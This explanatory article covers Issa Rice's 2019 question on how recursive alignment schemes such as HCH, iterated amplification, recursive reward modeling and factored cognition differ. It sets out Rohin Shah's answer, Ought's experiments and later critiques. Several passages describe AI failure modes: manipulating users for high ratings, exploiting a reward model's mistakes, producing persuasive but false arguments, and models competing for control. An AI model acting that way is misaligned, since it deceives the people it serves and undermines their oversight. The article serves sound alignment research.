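# Issa Rice's 2019 question on how iterative and recursive approaches to AI alignment differ

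## What Rice asked and the answer he received

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. In the second half of the 2010s, researchers proposed several related ideas for how people can train an AI on tasks whose results they cannot check unaided. Most of these ideas divide a hard task into easier ones, or use the AI from one round of training to help people supervise the next, which is why they are called "recursive" and "iterative". On 21 September 2019, Issa Rice asked how eight of them differ on LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment research appears. Rohin Shah answered by sorting them by two properties. The thread was small, with 33 points and 14 comments in the listing of Rice's posts.

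### The problem the proposals share

Machine learning needs a training signal, a measure of how well a system is doing that can be used to improve it. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted these signals by where they come from. A program can supply the signal for a game of Go, since the rules determine who won. A person can supply it for labeling images or driving a car well, either by doing the task or by judging an attempt. Other tasks, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, are too big for one person to do or judge. One could wait several years to see how the economy does, but feedback that slow is very hard to learn from. In practice people use a proxy they can measure quickly, which Christiano and colleagues thought was dangerous. An AI that maximizes users' satisfaction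 ratings may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into rating it highly.

Andreas Stuhlmüller, the founder of Ought, a nonprofit that ran experiments on delegating hard questions, gave a more everyday example in a 2019 talk. Someone who wears glasses asks experts whether to have laser eye surgery. One says no, because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another says yes, because the operation will pay for itself over ten years. The person cannot tell which answer is better and cannot fully check the reasoning, because the experts know more. Some smaller questions within this one are much easier. For example, anyone can read ten Reddit posts about the surgery and see which of two summaries is accurate.

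Two standard training methods run into this problem in different ways. In imitation learning, a model learns to reproduce what a demonstrator does, so somebody has to be able to do the task. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things out, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behavior to earn more, so somebody (or some program) has to be able to tell good attempts from bad ones. That is often easier than doing the task, and in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assumed that it is for many tasks. They named yes-or-no questions as an exception, but thought the assumption held for these too if the user also wanted an explanation. When a task is hard enough, however, people can neither demonstrate it nor judge attempts at it.

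Amplification and distillation are meant to carry training beyond that point. Amplifying an agent means making it more capable by giving it more resources, usually copies of itself to consult. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes a person who must defend a collection of servers and routers. The person splits the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact, then hands the pieces to AI systems that can already manage work of that size. This works only if the person can identify the smaller parts and do the smallest ones, such as judging whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious. The person and the assistants together can do more than either could alone, but they are slow and expensive to run. Distillation trains one faster model to reproduce what the team does, and that model can then join a new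 team as an assistant.

### Rice's question

Rice, in *Portfolio of Issa Rice*, lists the question among his work on AI safety, alongside a timeline of the field and AI Watch, a website that tracks its people, organizations and research agendas. He started AI Watch partly because he kept hearing that there were only around sixty AI safety researchers, and nobody who said so produced the list. His LessWrong question began with a list too:

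- ALBA, an earlier scheme by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. Rice had not looked into it, having the impression that iterated amplification had replaced it.
- HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an imagined process in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. It has a weak and a strong version.
- Iterated amplification, or IDA, which alternates amplification and distillation so that a model grows more capable round by round.
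- Debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judges who won.
- Meta-execution, Christiano's method for letting agents work on questions too large for any one of them to read.
- Recursive reward modeling, which trains assistants to help people evaluate the next, more capable agent.
- Factored cognition, the hypothesis that difficult thinking can be split into small pieces handled separately, and the research that tests it.
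- Factored evaluation, the same idea applied to judging work instead of doing it.

Rice wanted a "minimal set" of parameters for one basic template, so that he could get each scheme by choosing a value for each parameter. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* contains a small example of this. It starts from a function H, which stands for one short piece of work by a helper. Calling H several times in a row, and passing each partial answer to the next call, gives iteration. Letting each instance of H call further instances, up to a total of *n* calls, gives recursion. Removing the limit on *n* gives HCH. The two parameters in this example are how the calls connect and how many there may be.

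For the eight items on his list Rice proposed nine dimensions, most of them with tentative values.

Three of the differences Rice suggested concern the agents inside a scheme: their capability, the communication allowed between them, and the depth of the recursion. He thought that HCH uses human-level agents, while in the other schemes the agents improve with each round. He also thought that strong HCH permits more flexible communication than weak HCH, and he saw a similar distinction between "low bandwidth" and "high bandwidth" oversight in iterated amplification, which concerns how much an overseer may take in at once. He guessed that iterated amplification uses one step of recursion and the other schemes any number. The 2018 experiments support his guess about iterated amplification, at least for training, since Christiano and colleagues performed a single step of decomposition in each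 iteration. If all goes well, though, the final agent approximates an exponentially large team.

Four more dimensions concern oversight and the division of labor. Rice asked who splits the questions, and answered that the human does so in HCH, iterated amplification, factored cognition and factored evaluation, while in debate the two opposing AIs choose the branches. Christiano and colleagues allowed that a sophisticated enough agent might take over even the job of finding a useful subquestion. Rice also asked who evaluates the work, a role he called the overseer. In debate and factored evaluation, it was a human. He thought the choice was open in iterated amplification, and quoted a passage from Christiano's essay in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, where an AI, Arthur, can advise his human overseer, Hugh, or himself oversee a more powerful successor. What the overseer does was a separate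 dimension, but Rice suspected that it followed from the training method and might not belong in a minimal set. The last dimension was the amount of human feedback per round. Debate has one verdict at the end, while factored evaluation has a judgment at every node of the question tree, perhaps by a different person each time. Ought's experiments did use a different judge for each follow-up question.

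The other two dimensions were the training method used in distillation and whether a scheme separates doing a task from evaluating it. Rice thought that iterated amplification could use different training methods, that factored cognition used imitation learning, and that factored evaluation and recursive reward modeling used reinforcement learning. He listed no training method for HCH, which seemed to him to consist only of amplification. He thought factored evaluation had experts and a separate evaluator, while factored cognition had only someone doing the task.

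Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), published five weeks after the question, supports Rice on both points but uses the words differently. In March 2019 Ought had moved from "factored generation" to factored evaluation. A participant in a generation experiment might have to list the nouns in a sentence, while a participant in an evaluation experiment would choose the better of two proposed answers to the same question. Ought counted both as factored cognition, so Rice's contrast was really between generation and evaluation. Ought also connected separation with training. Generation yields demonstrations, which are enough for a model that can copy them exactly. Other models also need a way to compare imperfect copies, and evaluation provides this as a reward function.

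Rice asked for corrections, missing dimensions and help with the values he did not know. He offered to write up the table if he could fill in enough of it. He also invited anyone who found the comparison useless or wrongly framed to say so and explain the correct framing.

### Shah's answer

Shah took up that last invitation. He was used to summarizing other people's proposals, having founded a weekly digest of alignment research in 2018 while a PhD student at Berkeley, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter*. He objected that Rice seemed to treat all the items as things one could build. To Shah, an approach to alignment had to be something people could some day implement that would lead to aligned AI, and only part of the list qualified. Rice had already partly conceded this when he remarked that HCH and some of the others were not strictly approaches.

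Shah's first property, implementation, has three values. An idea is theoretical if carrying it out would take infinite computation. It is implementable without machine learning if humans can carry it out, though very inefficiently. The third group of ideas needs machine learning. Humans still take part, but the hope is that the system will be efficient enough to compete with unaligned AI. Shah reserved the name "approaches to alignment" for this third group.

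The second property is whether learning is task-based or reward-based. In a task-based scheme, the agent learns to perform a particular task or to reason in a particular way, while in a reward-based scheme it learns to provide a good reward signal for some other system. Shah thought task-based schemes were more elegant when everything works, but expected reward-based schemes to be more robust to real-world problems, such as training that falls short of its target.

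For this he cited Christiano's argument in *Against mimicry*, on Arbital. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in about three seconds in 95% of trials and drops them in the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail just as the person does. By many natural measures of resemblance, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. One such measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. The divergence of the robot's behavior from the person's is log(1/0.05), or about 3, if the robot always fails, but it is infinite if the robot ever stacks the blocks slowly, because the person never does that. A judge who scored results would prefer the slow success. Christiano thought it sensible to fall back on maximizing a score in such cases, but he still hoped to repair imitation, because maximization has its own problems.

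Shah classified the list as follows.

| Item | Shah's description, in brief | Implementation | How learning happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak HCH | An ideal in which each human can delegate to other agents | Theoretical | Task-based |
| Strong HCH | The same, with dialog and messages that can point to other agents | Theoretical | Task-based |
| Meta-execution | A way to handle questions too big for one agent to read | None given; a component of other approaches | None given |
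| Factored cognition | The hypothesis that strong HCH can solve arbitrary tasks | Without machine learning | Task-based |
| Factored evaluation | The parallel hypothesis that strong HCH can supply the rewards for training on any task | Without machine learning | Reward-based |
| Iterated amplification | Training an agent to behave like HCH of limited depth, then increasing the depth | Needs machine learning | Task-based |
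| Recursive reward modeling | Similar training, on tasks that help to evaluate the task of interest | Needs machine learning | Reward-based |
| Debate | Argument and counterargument; "not really a recursive method at all" | None given | None given |
| ALBA | Left out, for Rice's reason | None given | None given |

Only iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling count as approaches to alignment on this account. Debate would presumably count too, since AI systems do the arguing and the finished scheme therefore needs machine learning, but Shah assigned it neither property. He was also less confident about factored evaluation, which he said nobody had explained in detail. Stuhlmüller had described it in outline, under that name, in his talk that June.

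Shah's classification covers less ground than Rice's nine dimensions. Shah's implementation property, which has no counterpart among the nine, identifies what sort of thing each item is, something Rice took for granted in his template. Shah's division into task-based and reward-based is close to Rice's separation of doing from evaluating and partly overlaps with his training method. For example, Christiano and colleagues allowed that the amplified team might define a reward for the agent to maximize, but that agent would still be learning to answer questions. Shah's descriptions also touch on communication, in the two versions of HCH, and on depth, in iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling. His initial answer did not address the other five dimensions: the capability of the agents, who splits the questions, who evaluates, what the overseer does and how much feedback humans give.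 Rice returned to capability in the comments.

The two properties also don't generate the schemes in the way Rice had hoped. One property has three values and the other has two, which makes six combinations, and Shah's entries fill five of them. The properties do show that factored evaluation relates to factored cognition roughly as recursive reward modeling relates to iterated amplification, with a reward signal in place of the task itself. The empty combination, theoretical and reward-based, would be an unlimited HCH that supplies rewards, which is very nearly the subject of Shah's hypothesis of factored evaluation. Weak and strong HCH share a single combination, so telling them apart requires a question from Rice's list, what the agents may say to each other.

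## HCH, meta-execution and factored cognition

### Hugh and his machine

Both versions of HCH start from one person, whom Christiano calls Hugh. In Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first published in January 2016, Hugh can ask a machine questions. The machine answers each one exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine, so in effect he consults copies of himself. Christiano wanted a precise way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", roughly what a person would conclude after thinking for as long as they liked. He thought HCH had plenty of problems but knew of nothing better.

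Let H(Q, M) be Hugh's answer to question Q when he can consult a machine M. HCH is a machine M for which M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q. M appears on both sides of the equation, which readers of the post soon saw as a problem.

Richard Kennaway asked how the recursion ends. If the real Hugh hands his question to the machine, a perfect copy of him does the same, and nobody does any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that this happens only with some ways of using the machine. Hugh can answer the questions he is able to answer and split up those that are too complicated. If he is trying to prove a theorem, he might see that three lemmas would be enough and ask for a proof of each one separately. The copy who gets the first lemma might split it into three smaller ones, and so on until the copies get lemmas they can prove directly and pass the proofs back up. Kennaway took the condition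 to be that Hugh only asks questions that are smaller, in some well-ordered sense, than the one he received. He still wondered what the machine added, since it seemed to give the answer Hugh would have reached alone, only faster.

The commenter cousin_it raised a different problem, that many machines may satisfy the definition. If Hugh always passes his question on and repeats the answer he hears, the equation becomes M(Q) = M(Q), which is true of any machine. cousin_it's own example was a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Every copy would receive this answer from below and send it up, so the equation would hold. Christiano conceded that specifying Hugh leaves a whole class of solutions unless every chain of subquestions ends, and that if one of those solutions is bad, somebody has to rule it out.

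In practice, a budget makes the chains of subquestions end. In Ought's taxonomy, a person who asks a subquestion decides how much of their remaining budget the copy may use, and gets back whatever it doesn't use.

### Weak HCH, strong HCH and Shah's correction

The 2016 definition describes weak HCH, in which a copy receives a question, returns an answer and can't be consulted again. Strong HCH adds dialog and pointers, which are references in a message that let the recipient contact other copies. The names cause some confusion because Christiano later used "HCH" alone to mean the strong version, while many of his readers still used it to mean the weak one.

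Shah's answer to Rice originally included a second difference. He wrote that weak HCH recurses in a line, where each person consults one copy, who consults another. For example, the factorial 5! is 5 × 4!, so Hugh needs only one copy to find 4!, and that copy needs only one to find 3!.

Rice contrasted this with the comments under Christiano's post, where Christiano had mentioned a "branching factor" and Vaniver had given an example in which Hugh asks for three lemmas separately. Shah first replied that they must have meant strong HCH. Rice then asked how weak HCH could handle "Should I get laser eye surgery?", the question from Stuhlmüller's talk, since the natural way to break it down is to branch. He had also found that Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, described weak HCH as an infinite tree of people in boxes. Shah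 looked at the FAQ and Christiano's original post on strong HCH, agreed that both forms are trees, and edited his answer.

Christiano's comment supports the correction. He assumed a branching factor of ten and mentioned pointers as something that would strengthen the model, so the model already branched without them. Weak and strong HCH therefore differ only in how the people in the tree communicate.

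To answer the surgery question under weak HCH, Hugh might ask one copy of himself how common lasting complications are, a second what the operation costs compared with ten years of glasses, and a third how much former patients value doing without them. The first copy splits his question further, into which complications occur, how often, and how long they last. The splitting continues until a person can answer each question by reading a page or two. Each copy then passes his answer back up, and the Hugh at the top sees three short replies.

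Suppose the first reply is that complications are rare except in people with thin corneas, and Hugh has thin corneas. In weak HCH, he can't ask the copy who wrote the reply a follow-up question. He has to start a new copy and put everything relevant into the question, and he loses whatever the first copy read but left out of the reply. In strong HCH, he can send the first copy a follow-up question. He can also give the copy working on costs a pointer to the one who studied complications, so the two can work out how often patients need a second operation and what that adds to the bill.

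Nobody can run this exactly with real people. In Ought's description of strong HCH, each exchange produces a new version of the copy, and Hugh can go back to an earlier version that has not heard the later messages. A real helper cannot forget messages on request, so Ought suggested giving each message to a different worker along with the written notes so far. This loses anything the earlier worker knew but had not written down.

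Dialog may also undermine the reason for having a tree. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that if Hugh can keep returning to the same copy, he could ask it to make more progress each time and never divide the question. That leaves one agent overseeing another that thinks for much longer. The commenter thought this might still work, but saw it as trading security for capability.

### Three million years of work, one day at a time

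To get a sense of what HCH could do with limited resources, cousin_it proposed a tree with ten levels in which each person has one day to think and can make ten queries to the level below. The tenth level has a billion people, and the whole tree does 1,111,111,111 person-days of thinking, or about three million person-years, with nine-tenths of it at the bottom level. This partly answers Kennaway, since Hugh could not have done all that thinking alone.

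Christiano guessed that such a tree was roughly capable of going from "no calculus to general relativity", at least with pointers, but said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it doubted it because one day is not enough to become fluent even in calculus. He asked Christiano to describe a typical day for people at different levels of the tree, but Christiano did not reply there.

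Zhu's FAQ considers a similar case, in which people who know no calculus have to work out how to build a rocket. He thought this would be difficult for weak HCH but possible for strong HCH, in which he included a shared memory. Knowledge would build up in the memory, and the people would be like ants in a colony, none of which needs to understand the whole. He said he was still somewhat confused about the details. But somebody has to use the notes on calculus, and reading them takes time out of the same single day.

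Zhu also argued that enough ordinary thinking can replace exceptional ability. Suppose a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years, and someone with an IQ of 160 needs 100 years to match one year of that person's progress. If the same ratio holds between 140 and 160 and between 120 and 140, a person with an IQ of 120 could prove the theorem in 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. That is more than 600 times the labor in cousin_it's tree, and it is all done by one person who remembers their earlier work. The argument may be right about long reflection, but it leaves open whether people can divide that reflection into separate days of work.

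### Meta-execution

Even strong HCH requires someone who can read the question. Christiano designed meta-execution for cases where no one can, and summed it up as a combination of annotated functional programming, strong HCH and a level of indirection.

Annotated functional programming lets people work with inputs too large for any one of them to read. A message can contain pointers to other messages, and the recipient sees what a pointer refers to only if they choose to open it. Hugh could hand over a thousand-page medical file as "the first page, and the rest", and each copy could open only the part they need. In the same way, a team can sort a list of a million items even though no member could read the whole list. "Functional" means that people can't change existing messages and can only compose new ones. Ought explains that this keeps each person's job clear, which is to return whatever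 would most help the person who asked. If people could alter shared records, they would also have to think about everyone else who might be relying on those records.

Strong HCH lets people create further copies, send them messages and pass along pointers to them.

The level of indirection changes what the people in the tree decide. In ordinary strong HCH, Hugh reads the surgery question and decides to ask about complications. In meta-execution, the question is behind a pointer, and a tree of people works out what an agent who received it should do next. They might open the first few words, find that the question concerns an operation, and eventually reply that the agent should ask about complications. The system then carries out that step. In Ought's notation, if M_H is a mechanism whose steps a human H performs, meta-execution replaces H with another copy of the mechanism, which gives M_{M_H},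 so a tree of people makes each decision that one person made before.

This takes a very large number of operations. Christiano suggested an initial budget of perhaps a billion, where looking at an object or sending a message each counts as one. But no single person has to see a whole input, so a text that would mislead or manipulate Hugh if he read all of it may be harmless when many people each examine a small piece. When people make a decision without opening a pointer, they can also reuse that decision for anything else the pointer might refer to.

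Shah had called meta-execution "more a component of other approaches". Rice quoted Christiano's formula and said meta-execution sounded like a specific implementation, while annotated functional programming sounded like the component. Shah agreed that he had described it wrongly, and said he had been thinking of the functional programming and the indirection together. His original description was not far off, though, because Christiano offered meta-execution as a way of carrying out amplification, which makes it a complete method that is also part of a larger scheme.

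The indirection puzzled other readers too. In a separate LessWrong question, Liam Donovan asked what it added, and guessed that without it the tree would start from the question someone wants answered rather than from "what should the agent do next". He also asked whether the first two parts mainly make the system more capable while the indirection mainly makes it more secure. Both guesses fit the descriptions above, since pointers and dialog already let a team handle inputs of any size, and the indirection means no one person has to see a dangerous input in full.

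### Two hypotheses and Ought's experiments

HCH is useful only if people can break hard questions into smaller ones. Shah's factored cognition hypothesis is that strong HCH can do this well enough to solve any task, and the factored evaluation hypothesis is that it can do so well enough to supply the reward for any task. Even if either hypothesis is true, HCH's answers might not be aligned.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a person who has fifteen minutes and a computer. They can answer many questions, but not one about supersymmetry if they have never heard of it. Suppose they can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have fifteen minutes but run so fast that their answers arrive immediately. Then suppose each copy can delegate to 100 copies too. Ought wanted to know which tasks would remain impossible no matter how many times this step was repeated.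 This mattered in practice because a machine learning system can learn to imitate a record of many small steps of reasoning.

Goldhaber and Evans ran the first large experiment, with input from Ought, between September and November 2018, and describe it in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020). Each player spent ten minutes on a programming problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles, and then left their notes and code for the next player. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four.

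The game had problems that are relevant to the hypothesis. One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest chain, which had 41 players, a mistake in one line of code remained at the end because nobody had time to find it.

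The result of four out of 40 is less bad than it sounds, because the players put in only 48 hours altogether, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and 15 of the problems had chains of five people or fewer. Many of the problems got less work than one person might have needed. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay with inexperienced players was probably less efficient than working alone. The relay also gave each player the whole problem and everyone's notes, whereas in a tree each person would see only their own part.

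Ought's later experiments used trees, and had participants judge work rather than do it. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), an expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then argued for the claim, using subclaims and quotes from the review, and a second expert added quotes that might undermine each step. The judges had not read the review, and each judgment concerned a single step. Some judges estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true, and others estimated how likely a subclaim was given the quotes. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if all its steps did.

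Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With arguments that included subclaims, the method classified 69% of 49 claims correctly, accepting ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. With quotes but no subclaims, it classified 65% correctly. Ought chose the settings that gave these figures after seeing the data. With another setting, accuracy fell to 59%, and four in ten of the accepted claims were false. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought could not tell whether adding subclaims had helped.

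Some of the errors came from dividing up the task. One false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, was supported by quotes about "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which in context meant immature adults. The evidence against the claim was scattered through the review, and the second expert could not fit it into a short quote. In other cases the judges failed to notice that evidence was missing. Ought hoped that larger trees and rebuttals in the experts' own words would help, but had not yet tried them.

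### Wentworth's critique

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published an attack on the whole approach, which he labeled an uharitable rant. He called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy". He wrote that real bureaucracies get poor results even though most people in them are decent and trying to help, because it is hard to coordinate people and to define clean boundaries between their jobs. For example, he argued that a business owner and a lawyer usually write a worse contract together than a business owner who knows the law. He also cited a participant in the relay game, who had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that occasionally one person ignored them and solved the problem alone. However, Goldhaber and Evans describe one problem that players solved by quickly building on each other's work.

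Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, objected that economists' models of why organizations are inefficient depend on people wanting different things, a problem that copies of one person would not have. Wentworth replied that he had seen plenty of coordination problems at startups of about twenty people who shared a goal. He also described a failure that could happen without bad intentions. Somewhere in an enormous tree, a copy drops its task and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is persuasive enough, the copies at each level pass it on whether or not it is true, and the person at the top receives the most persuasive messages out of a huge number. This is close to cousin_it's universal answer, except that it can occur in a finite tree.

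Shah also replied that he had predicted the relay would go badly before anyone played it, so the result had not changed his mind. He thought AI systems would have advantages over companies. Designers could work out an elaborate protocol once and give it to every copy of a model, while a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this, but said that the proposals should then make it more central and that researchers should test it on people. Shah also noted that if each agent can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate an organization of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, which could use strategies that no human organization can. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

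Neither of them claimed that dividing work always fails or always succeeds. Wentworth agreed that production lines and competitive markets divide work well, but he objected that an alignment strategy needs nearly every important problem to divide, including the subproblems, and that one that doesn't can spoil the result. Another commenter used engineering projects to explain why some problems might not divide. Ten people can design a better device than one, he said, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and end up with overlapping knowledge. For example, a fault in a laser may be easiest to fix by changing the software, but he said a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would never find that out. His example counts most heavily against weak HCH, where a copy who notices such a connection can only mention it in a reply to the person above.

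In an early test on a language model, EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models, had GPT-3 break complex arithmetic tasks into steps. GPT-3, a 2020 model that was notably bad at arithmetic, completed tasks this way that it otherwise could not do. The experiment shows that dividing a task can let a model do more than it manages in one attempt, but it addresses the easier side of the problem, because people have known for centuries how to divide a long sum. Wentworth had made the same complaint about two papers that reported good results on tasks that were easy to divide, with the divisions written by hand.

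## Iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling

Nobody could assemble the team that HCH describes, and the people in Ought's experiments were slow. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling, the two ideas Shah counted as approaches to alignment, use a smaller team of one person and some AI assistants, and they use it only to train a model. In iterated amplification the team usually writes answers for the model to copy, while in recursive reward modeling it judges the model's own attempts.

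### The two training loops

Christiano and colleagues call the model X and the person H. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H receives a question, thinks of a subquestion that would help, and gets X's answer to it. After a fixed number of subquestions, H writes a final answer, and the system records every step.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict which subquestions H would ask and what H would conclude from the replies.
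3. H′ takes H's place and works with X on many more questions, which produces a large set of questions with answers.
4. X learns to give those answers directly, without asking subquestions.

At first X answers at random and is no help to H, so it can learn only the simple answers that H finds alone. Once X has learned those, H can use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns these answers too. H and X together stay a little ahead of X alone, and X keeps learning from the answers they produce.

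No outside score defines a good answer. To compare two designs for a city's public transport, for example, H might ask X about the usefulness, cost and risks of each. H must then decide how much extra cost a shorter wait is worth, and X has to learn that value judgment from how H combines the replies.

Recursive reward modeling builds on ordinary reward modeling, in which an agent attempts a task and the user gives feedback on the results. A reward model learns to predict the user's judgments, and the agent learns by reinforcement to score well with the reward model. Leike and colleagues train a first agent, A₁, this way on a task the user can judge without help. A₁ then helps the user judge a second agent, A₂, on a harder task, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on, with the user doing a smaller share of the evaluation each time.

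Their example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. To reward it alone, the user would have to read every draft in full. Instead, assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose, and the user scores the novel using their reports. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, so the user can train the assistants by reward modeling too.

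With iterated amplification, the person might ask X for a plot, then for characters to suit it, then for one chapter at a time, and put the pieces together. X would learn to produce that novel from the original request. In recursive reward modeling, nobody has to write a novel for the agent to copy, and the agent may write one that neither the user nor the assistants would have thought of. Shah's term "reward-based" describes the assistants better than the agent, since the assistants learn to help evaluate novels while the agent learns to write them.

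The user has to think of everything the assistants should check. If no assistant checks whether the novel copies an existing book, nothing stops the agent from copying one. Leike and colleagues suggested that one agent could propose a list of things to check and another could look for omissions. They left open whether small mistakes by one agent lead to larger mistakes in the next. If those mistakes stay within bounds, and reward modeling produces an aligned agent each time, one can argue by induction that the whole series of agents is aligned.

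### Whether one is a kind of the other

Rice questioned Shah's description of iterated amplification as "task-based". He had understood that it could be task-based or reward-based, depending on the training method used in distillation, and he had seen a discussion that seemed to treat recursive reward modeling as an instance of iterated amplification. Shah replied that he had meant the imitation-based version, the standard example and the one most introductions explain.

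The 2018 papers support Rice. Leike and colleagues described their method as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling instead of supervised learning or imitation. Christiano and colleagues had allowed for training the learner, X, on rewards, and suspected that many important applications would involve this. Shah's entry for iterated amplification is therefore correct only for the imitation-based version.

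Rice himself distinguished imitation-based IDA from IDA based on reinforcement learning (RL) in an October 2019 post about how people or AI systems might work out what humans really want after long reflection. RL-based IDA represents values explicitly in a reward function, although Rice wondered whether this was explicit enough. In imitation-based IDA, the values may only show in how the system behaves, unless somebody asks it what they are.

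In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) looked at what each variant would become with unlimited training. A model that perfectly imitates a person who consults the model ends up as HCH. In approval-based amplification, the model instead tries to maximize the approval of a person who can consult an earlier model. This generally leads to a tree in which people alternate with models, rather than to HCH. Each model in the tree tries to maximize the approval of a person advised by another such model. Recursive reward modeling gives a similar tree, with a process of reward modeling in place of each approval.

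This is a more serious correction to Shah's answer than Rice's correction was, because Shah had described both schemes as approximations of HCH. The main reason to hope that HCH is safe is that it contains only people, whose behavior the designers can influence. A model that learns from approval or reward can produce ideas no person would have had. This could make it more capable, but could also lead it to produce bad but convincing arguments. Hubinger added that recursive reward modeling can teach long-term strategies, and that models with different goals for the final result might compete for control of the tree.

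One of Hubinger's proposals also mixes the two kinds of training, teaching the model to imitate the team and rewarding it when the team does well at some task. The limit is again HCH if the designers gradually shift the weight toward imitation, or whatever behavior scores best if they shift it toward reward.

### Why Shah expected rewards to be more robust

Shah's evidence for this was Christiano's essay on mimicry. Christiano liked imitation because a perfect copy never does anything its user wouldn't do. It won't plot to take over the world unless the user would. People are bad at many tasks, so Arbital's copy of the essay suggests imitating a person who already has help from another AI, which is the same idea as amplification.

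The guarantee fails when the imitation is imperfect, as with the robot that could succeed only by stacking its blocks more slowly than the person. Christiano concluded that imitation does not really guarantee that an agent will do only what its user would do, and that nobody should want such a guarantee.

Iterated amplification runs into this problem in every round, because X never copies the team perfectly. Suppose the team's novel has a complicated plot that X cannot keep track of. X may learn by imitation to write just as many subplots without making them fit together. A judge scoring the results would prefer a simpler story that X could finish properly.

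Rewards can also fail when an agent learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Leike and colleagues reproduced a result from Atari games in which researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score according to the reward model rose while its real score in the game plummeted. Leike and colleagues recommended continuing to collect feedback during training, and thought such exploitation might be the greatest weakness of reward modeling. Shah's claim is plausible for a model that can't match its teacher, but it doesn't extend to a model that finds flaws in its reward.

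In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) explained why they think six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, including one by Christiano, are wrong. Iterated amplification instead imitates a human who relies on earlier models, so their conclusion may not carry over if errors build up from round to round.

### The 2018 experiments

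Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five small problems from computer science. They used a program in place of H, so no person divided any questions. Problem sizes grew from 8 to 64 during training, and a problem got harder whenever X predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly.

| Problem | What X had to work out | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated up to 63 times | 7,000 |
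| Sequential assignments | The value of one variable in a list of definitions that depend on each other | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label that belongs to a group of connected points | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of one-way links | 24,000 |

X learned all five almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, with somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. Iterated amplification needed at most 24,000 calls to H, while the model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples.

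The shortest-path problem shows how X can improve without seeing a correct answer. H asks X for the first step of the route, then gets a second suggestion by asking again or by picking a neighboring point at random. If both are possible first steps, H asks X about distances and keeps the closer one. X then learns to give that suggestion straight away.

The difference between 24,000 and tens of millions is less impressive than it looks, because each call to H came from a program already built to divide the problem, and H could look up basic facts, such as whether two points were connected, without error. The experiments showed that the loop can be stable and efficient when good divisions are available. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can divide real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messier divisions that people would make. OpenAI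 described the domains as simple toys when it announced the work.

### How deep the recursion goes

Rice guessed that iterated amplification allows only one step of recursion. A commenter replied that the agent is always learning to do one more step than it already can, so repeated training can reach any depth.

For example, in permutation powering, H finds where an item goes after 2k repeats of a shuffle by asking X where it goes after k repeats, then where it goes from there after another k. H can work out two or three repeats without X's help. Once X has learned those, H and X together can do four to seven. Once X learns those, they can do eight to fifteen, and two more levels bring them to 63. H divides each question only once, but X's answers already contain the results of earlier divisions.

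Mistakes also pass from one level to the next. If X is right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, two calls in a row are both right only about 90% of the time. In the experiment, the team was slightly less accurate at each depth than X was at the depth below.

Somebody in the thread then asked whether this account of depth applies to every form of amplification. The answer was that it applies only when amplification means delegating to a tree of copies. If the agent may ask one copy a single question, repeated rounds produce a line of copies rather than a tree. Christiano had described something like this in 2016, with one copy reading the question and leaving a hint for another. The other counterexample was an agent that receives more and more facts and consults no copies, which looks nothing like HCH. Both methods may make the agent more capable in every round, but the number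 of rounds is no longer the depth of a tree.

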